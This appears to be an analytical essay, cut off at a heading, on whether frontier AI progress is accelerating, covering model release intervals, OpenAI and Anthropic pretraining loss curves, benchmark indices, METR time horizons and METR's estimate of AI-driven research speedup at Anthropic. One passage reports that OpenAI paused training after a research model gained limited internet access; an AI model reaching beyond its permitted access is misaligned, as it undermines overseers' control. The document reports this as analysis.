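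| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 (1) | 126 (2) | 217 (1) |
| 2024 | 156 (2) | 106 (2) | 118 (1) |
| 2025 | 97 (5) | 75 (5) | 238 (3) |
| 2026 | 67–75 (5) | 48–72 (6) | 93 (3) |

OpenAI and Anthropic release flagships more often than they did in 2023, but most of the increase had happened by the end of 2025. The investor Tunguz, using data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also found no upward trend in the major labs' release rate after November 2025. Google's median for 2026 is unreliable because it is based on only three intervals, which varied widely (93, 236 and 28 days).

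With so few intervals, one doubtful release can change a median considerably. GPT-5.1 was a modest upgrade to GPT-5, and excluding it would raise OpenAI's median for 2025 from 97 days to 120.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a stricter rule and found much the same pattern. It tested management professor Ethan Mollick's claim that even weak self-improvement should make labs release models faster, and that this was visible only at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six major models and OpenAI five. Google's rate had been flat until it caught up that spring, and Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025. SwiftAlerts warns that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern.

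### New names for old models

A new model name can refer to a newly pretrained model, an older model with more post-training, or a smaller, cheaper version. These take very different amounts of work.

Google's median release interval depends heavily on whether smaller models are counted. Google went almost eight months without a new flagship, from February to October 2026, but in that time it released Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. Counting Flash models and the two cheaper versions of Gemini 4 would reduce its 2026 median from 93 days to 28, making its releases look rapid despite the long gap between flagships.

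Two names can also refer to one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Some flagship models are available only briefly. Google announced on 1 December that it would retire Gemini 4 Argon, seven weeks after opening it to the public, and redirect its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon (Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the notice).

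Newly pretrained models are the most interesting for the pace of development, because pretraining is the longest single step. Labs rarely state which releases are new in this sense, so the following list for OpenAI is partly inferred:

| Model | Days since the previous one | Evidence of new pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | Stated |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 426 | Inferred |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 290 | Stated |
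| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 420 | Reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 133 | Inferred |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 75 | Inferred, weakly |

The Deep Feed's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If so, the five flagships released between them were all built on older base models. A lab can release a new base model after relatively little reinforcement learning, then release versions that have had more, getting a steady supply of upgrades from one pretraining run.

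Sources disagree on whether GPT-5.2 is a new base model. Miraflow, a software vendor, counts it as more post-training on the same base. But its knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest information in its training data, was 11 months later than that of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI charged 40 percent more for it, both of which one would expect of a new and larger model. Counting GPT-5.2 as a new base would split the 420-day gap before GPT-5.5 into gaps of 287 and 133 days.

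The evidence that OpenAI pretrained the last two models from scratch is indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining among the areas of research behind that model, and the model's knowledge cutoff is April 2026, about four months later than GPT-5.5's. GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff is 18 May. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart of base-model loss also includes GPT-6.2 Astra. However, a lab can add newer text to an existing base model by continuing its pretraining, so this evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI started from scratch.

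On either reading of GPT-5.2, OpenAI seems to have released newly pretrained models more often in 2026 than before. For flagships in general, the intervals between releases shortened mostly earlier. The finding about newly pretrained models is based on two or three intervals, though, and the shortest is the least certain.

Anthropic and Google provide less information. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 an upgrade, but TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, which is compatible with either new or continued pretraining. For Google, whole version numbers are a rough way to identify new pretraining runs. The first models of successive Gemini generations reached programmers at intervals of 364, 342 and 329 days. If each new number marks a new pretraining run, which is only a guess, Google's cycle has shortened by about a tenth in two years.

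### Why release dates move

Research speed determines the earliest date a company could release a model. The actual date also depends on business decisions, hardware, testing and governments.

Competition encourages companies to release at about the same time. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the 17th. Releases are so frequent that this cluster could be chance, but a company with a nearly finished model has an obvious reason to respond quickly to a rival's launch. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers saw the model get stuck in unproductive loops and stop before finishing tasks. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements, so it was evidently still changing the model shortly before launch.

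Compute limits both training and release. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A run of that size has to wait until the site is ready. A finished model also needs chips to answer customers' requests. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to keep enough capacity for existing work and new applications.

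Staged releases delay public access by days or weeks. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, after months of delays and with no timeline for public access (The Express Tribune, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). The public got it 13 days later. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first.

OpenAI paused some of its model development twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If the second pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by the full 11 days, the model would otherwise have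 been released 64 days after GPT-6 Astra instead of 75. But the pause might have affected only later models, or staff might have used the time for work they had to do anyway. The release dates alone don't show which happened.

A fixed government review period delays the public's access to each model without making releases less frequent in the long run. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If a lab that finishes a model every 60 days began holding each one back for 30, the first interval between releases would grow to 90 days, but later ones would return to 60 because every model would be equally late. The intervals would keep changing only if the length of the review varied.

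The government can also force a company to withdraw a model that is already public. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. The table doesn't show this 19-day gap because it lists only the dates when public access began. In October, the law and national security publication Lawfare argued that the US now has a licensing system in practice, and noted that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

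### Models that only the lab can use

The model a lab uses for its own research may be well ahead of the one it sells. Five days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published a loss figure for an unreleased model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham kept that model separate from the public ones when they fitted a trend.

Release dates track the pace of development only if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it stays the same. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 90 days, and competition makes it cut the delay by 20 days with each release. The public then sees a new model every 70 days, even though development has not sped up. If the lab instead starts finishing models every 70 days but holds each one back 20 days longer than the last, it will still release one every 90 days, and outsiders won't see that development has sped up.

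The delay between finishing a model and releasing it cannot keep shrinking or growing for long. It cannot fall below zero, and a lab that kept extending it would eventually be selling obsolete models. Changes in the delay therefore matter less over several years, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's release intervals have fallen too much since 2023 for earlier release of finished models to be the only cause. Over a single year, changes in the delay could easily account for a difference of a few weeks per release, which is about the size of the change between 2025 and 2026.

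A model's knowledge cutoff limits how long a lab could have held the finished model before release, since the lab cannot finish a model before collecting its training data. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 183 days after the cutoff listed in TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, so OpenAI cannot have had the finished model for more than about six months. Most of that time probably went into training and testing.

METR evaluated Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.2, in September, and Anthropic released it on 9 November. A working version therefore existed at least 40 days before the release and, given the model's June cutoff, at most about five months before. For at least those 40 days, the best Claude model available to the general public was still Fable 5.1.

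## Are successive models improving faster?

By most measures, models are improving faster than in 2023, but the speedup began at different times on different measures. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply only in 2026. Indices that combine many benchmarks began rising faster around 2024, and for the field as a whole they have not clearly sped up again since. The length of task that models can complete also seems to be growing faster, though the tests used to measure it are running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models.

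### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published OpenAI's record on 22 November 2026, partly to persuade other labs to agree on common limits based on loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. On OpenAI's private sample of code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Newer models have gone below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. The average probability (geometric mean) that a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

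Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to the public models' loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the three years before.

The early rate averages over very uneven progress. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the 0.08 drop took a year, it was about half as fast as the 2026 fall, but if one counts from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, it was faster. The recent fall is therefore exceptional compared with 2023 to 2025, but perhaps not compared with the period before GPT-4.

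### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

If a lab multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that its models' loss will fall by a little less each year.

For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast on an unchanged curve, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing by half each year, it would have had to grow about 18-fold a year after February 2026 (1.5 to the power 7.1). If it had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow about 19,000-fold, which isn't believable. So either OpenAI's pretraining had been advancing unusually slowly, as the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, or better methods moved its models onto a different curve, or both.

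Nobody knows how low loss can go, which makes the size of the recent improvement hard to judge. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists this unknown floor as a weakness of the measure. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37 percent of the loss that training could remove. If it is 0.70, the same fall removed 71 percent, leaving much less to remove.

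### What could distort the curve

Loss is an average per token, so it changes when a lab changes its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of about 0.96. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase says the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, GPT-4o was better than it looks, the early part of the curve is too flat, and the factor of 7.1 is too high. The tokenizer change would not explain why loss fell so quickly after February 2026.

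Changes in training data are a more serious problem, because a model predicts text better when its training data resembles that text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained on the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. It used benchmark scores, since loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. In these experiments, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by 3.7. If data contributes as much at OpenAI, the loss curve partly reflects what the company chose to train on. More code in the training mix, for example, would lower the loss on a sample of code without making the model better at much else.

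The sample is private and, by OpenAI's account, small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out. One possible cause is that OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code in the sample. Later models that resemble them, or were trained on their output, would then predict that code more easily.

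The steep part of the fit also depends on only a few models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, from February 2025, so most of the drop in loss must have come after April 2026. The bend in February is where two straight lines fit best, but nothing may have changed that month.

Finally, a capable model can have a high loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. Nobody has accused OpenAI of such tricks, but the example shows why outsiders would need to inspect the training methods before relying on the loss figure.

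### Anthropic's curve and what loss misses

Anthropic responded on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and discussed the weaknesses of the measure. The curve runs from the first Claude, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss drops sharply for the November model, which also did much better than Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's overall capability assessment.

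The two companies' loss values are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that only the slopes can be compared. Even this comparison is rough, because an easy sample has less loss to remove than a hard one.

Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not include anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He illustrates this with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. oaoage reproduces his figures for four OpenAI models:

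| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on nearly the same base. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain at similar loss, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140.

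Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because a lab can change the figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Kaplan adds that a cap would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's chart also leaves out how much compute each model took to train. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs. A better architecture or better synthetic data should lower the loss at a given amount of compute, while a bigger run on the same recipe moves further along the same curve. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. They include models that advanced the frontier, so enormous training runs were apparently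 not necessary for Anthropic's progress.

### Indices of many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. An index can cover a longer period because it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses an index of mathematical ability in which the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent with one more unit of ability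 and 88 percent with two.

Epoch used this index as one of four measures in its test for acceleration, published in April 2026. The others were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve will always fit old data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It fitted each curve to the earliest results, compared the forecast with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

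Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards fit almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Epoch also checked that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster, by filling in values for the days between releases.

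WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions labs have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

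Even within programming, benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. METR reported in a March 2026 note that software project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

The index has risen at a steady rate since the arrival of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the leading ECI score was 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 150.0 when GPT-5 came out in August and 158.6 in March 2026. The score rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, but each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the rate could have changed modestly without showing in these data.

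### Task length

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR gives a model many tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Understanding AI puts the horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase. GPT-5 may finish a three-hour task in much less than three hours.

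Time horizons had a doubling time of slightly over six months from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A more recent summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months. Epoch also found that growth had sped up, using a test based on the logarithm of the horizon.

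But a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-2 and GPT-5, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration.

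The newest models are difficult to measure because they solve nearly all of METR's test tasks. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. If both figures were exact, the horizon would have been doubling about every two months. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 13-fold. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of measuring it.

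Results for these models also depend more on the method of analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less. At a doubling time of four months, a 20 percent reduction equals a little more than five weeks of progress.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that doubles every horizon does not affect how fast they grow. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, though a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, a bias that remains untested.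 If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

METR released a new version of the test in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give an account of it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and their title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An average over all these tasks would depend heavily on how many of each kind METR included.

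Horizons measured on real work are far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a METR-style horizon extrapolated from the ECI. For an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the gap narrows to factors of 33 and 41. Part of the remaining gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from real tasks that no one could complete as described. More important for the question of speed, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

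### Why the measures bend at different times

The trend in OpenAI's loss changes slope in 2026, but neither the ECI nor the MCI, METR's own measure of capability, changes slope at the same point. We can't tell which measure is right by comparing the sizes of the changes, because a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in index points. Loss fell by 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3, while AECI rose by 22 points. AECI rose less than half as much from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, even though loss fell 14 times as much.

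The measures also follow different companies, since OpenAI's curve covers only OpenAI, while the leading ECI score comes from whichever lab is ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability has since advanced about twice as fast as before. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic used its faster growth to catch up, so the two changes do not add up to a fourfold acceleration of the field. A company can therefore accelerate for months without changing the slope of the combined index.

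Differences between companies cannot be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI's own models improved greatly on benchmarks while their loss stayed flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR proposed on 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why loss broke its trend while the capability measures did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual research.

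The idea is plausible because on most benchmarks a model can reason at length before it answers, but written reasoning does not lower its loss. Suppose that models gained one index point from better prediction and 14 from better use of long reasoning in 2025, then seven and eight in 2026. The index would rise by 15 points in both years, even though the contribution of pretraining had grown sevenfold.

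If this form of the hypothesis is correct, scores on benchmarks that allow only short answers should have started to rise faster in 2026, as the loss curve suggests. If they did not, the fall in loss may reflect OpenAI's code sample more than its models' abilities.

### Counting discoveries

Another approach is to count discoveries by people and models. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities but none for optimizations.

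Such counts depend on how many people are searching and how much they spend, as well as on the models' ability. August was also early to look for the effects of OpenAI's falling loss, because most of the drop came after April and outside researchers could not use GPT-6 Astra until September.

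## How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR based this guess on internal data, and Anthropic did not let it publish most of the evidence. Outsiders can still test the guess indirectly by comparing when progress sped up with when AI began to do more of the work, and by checking how well other causes explain the speedup.

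### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could first use them. Those dates let METR place private models on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

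Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

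The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

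Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. They are also unsure how far the estimate applies to less well-specified work, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation.

This judgement rests on more than AECI, but the public cannot see most of the rest. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing all of it might not end the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

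In November, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the unredacted report, because the omitted information could help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

### What METR attributes to AI

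If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, AI's 80 percent share is an increase of about a third over the old pace. METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain. The figure applies only to the current acceleration, since METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

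METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so continued growth at the same rate cannot explain the acceleration. For example, if each quadrupling of compute adds eight points to the index, compute that quadruples every year adds eight points a year. To add 16 points in a year, compute would have to grow 16-fold. METR could check whether compute growth had sped up because it had data on training compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

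Sam McCandlish's public remarks about the modest training compute behind most Claude models of 2026 give this a little support.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The 80 percent therefore does not mean that Anthropic's models now improve themselves. If METR is right, the acceleration comes mostly from people who get more done with AI.

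### Had progress doubled by August?

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of overall progress as an early warning if AI is a plausible cause. METR had criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the related danger that AI might substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

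Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up of its research at less than twofold, but the private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

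METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The estimates continued to rise in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the document released with Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already met it.

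Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the choice of baseline matters much more. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR's estimate of 1.9 is relative to the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was a fifth higher than METR's baseline, the same data would give an acceleration of about 1.6. Anthropic could therefore double its recent pace and still be some way short of its own threshold.

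### Are researchers productive enough to explain it?

Cotra points out that AI must multiply researchers' output by far more than two to double overall progress. Capability grows through more training compute and better software, which here includes architectures, data and training methods. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the necessary factor at 2.5 to 3, but lowers the bottom of the range to 2 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

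Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so doing research two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about 12 times as productive.

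An uplift of 10 would be much more than the best outside estimate. Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged in the second quarter of 2026. His figure covers only coding agents, and models have improved since, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 within months would be remarkable. Self-reports are weak evidence for the higher figure, because developers in METR's trials judged their own speed badly.

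With the exponents Greenblatt proposed, an uplift of 2.5 would make software progress only 1.66 times as fast if compute for experiments followed its previous trend. Overall progress would then be about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, assuming software previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of it. This is close to METR's estimate with all developers included, but well below 1.9.

Extra compute for experiments could make up the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate budget. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, because otherwise they would have to wait for chips to test their additional ideas. If uplift and experiment compute both rose by a factor of 2.5, software would improve 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.75 to 2 times as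 fast, in line with METR's judgement.

On this view, AI accounts for less of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's exponents, 55 percent of the gain comes from labour and 45 percent from compute, so METR's 80 percent becomes 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for the added compute, with the rest unexplained.

Tadepalli has no figures for the extra compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. If chips became much more expensive as Anthropic used more of them, it would have added fewer. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as one would expect if coding had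 stopped being the main constraint.

Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the ideas nor the chips, and 80 percent could be fair. If someone took away the AI but left the chips, progress would fall by less. The second case is the relevant one for a regulator choosing between restricting AI research agents and restricting compute.

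### Reinforcement learning, a year late

OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist, who doubts that AI agents caused the second speedup at all. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because they were not good enough then. The simplest explanation may be that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year apart.

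The timing fits this account better than it fits AI assistance as the original cause. Most of the increase in code merged by Anthropic's staff came in 2026, after capabilities had begun to improve faster. A late start on reinforcement learning would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI had already sped up for much of METR's baseline period.

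But the timing does not fit reinforcement learning perfectly either. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the trend changed. For reinforcement learning to explain the change, Anthropic would have to have greatly expanded it that autumn, and outsiders do not know whether it did. METR's finding about compute does not settle this, because a lab can shift a steadily growing budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning without the total growing any faster.

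A gain of this kind should also fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted this before the assessment. It estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to take up a sizable share of compute. A lab that spends 1 percent of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold by taking 9 percent of the budget from other training, but a second tenfold increase would use the whole budget.

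Anthropic's faster pace had lasted a year when METR finished its work. According to METR, various causes started the acceleration and AI now sustains most of it. This could be right, but nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's trend as roughly straight since it sped up, so AI's contribution would have to have grown, by coincidence, about as fast as the other causes faded. The public benchmark scores don't show this shift, though the redacted evidence may.

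Pretraining loss is a partial test because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss dropped sharply with an unreleased model from November 2026, so the company has recently found a source of improvement other than reinforcement learning. But that model came too late for METR's assessment and is weak evidence about the previous year.

### A single jump from a larger model

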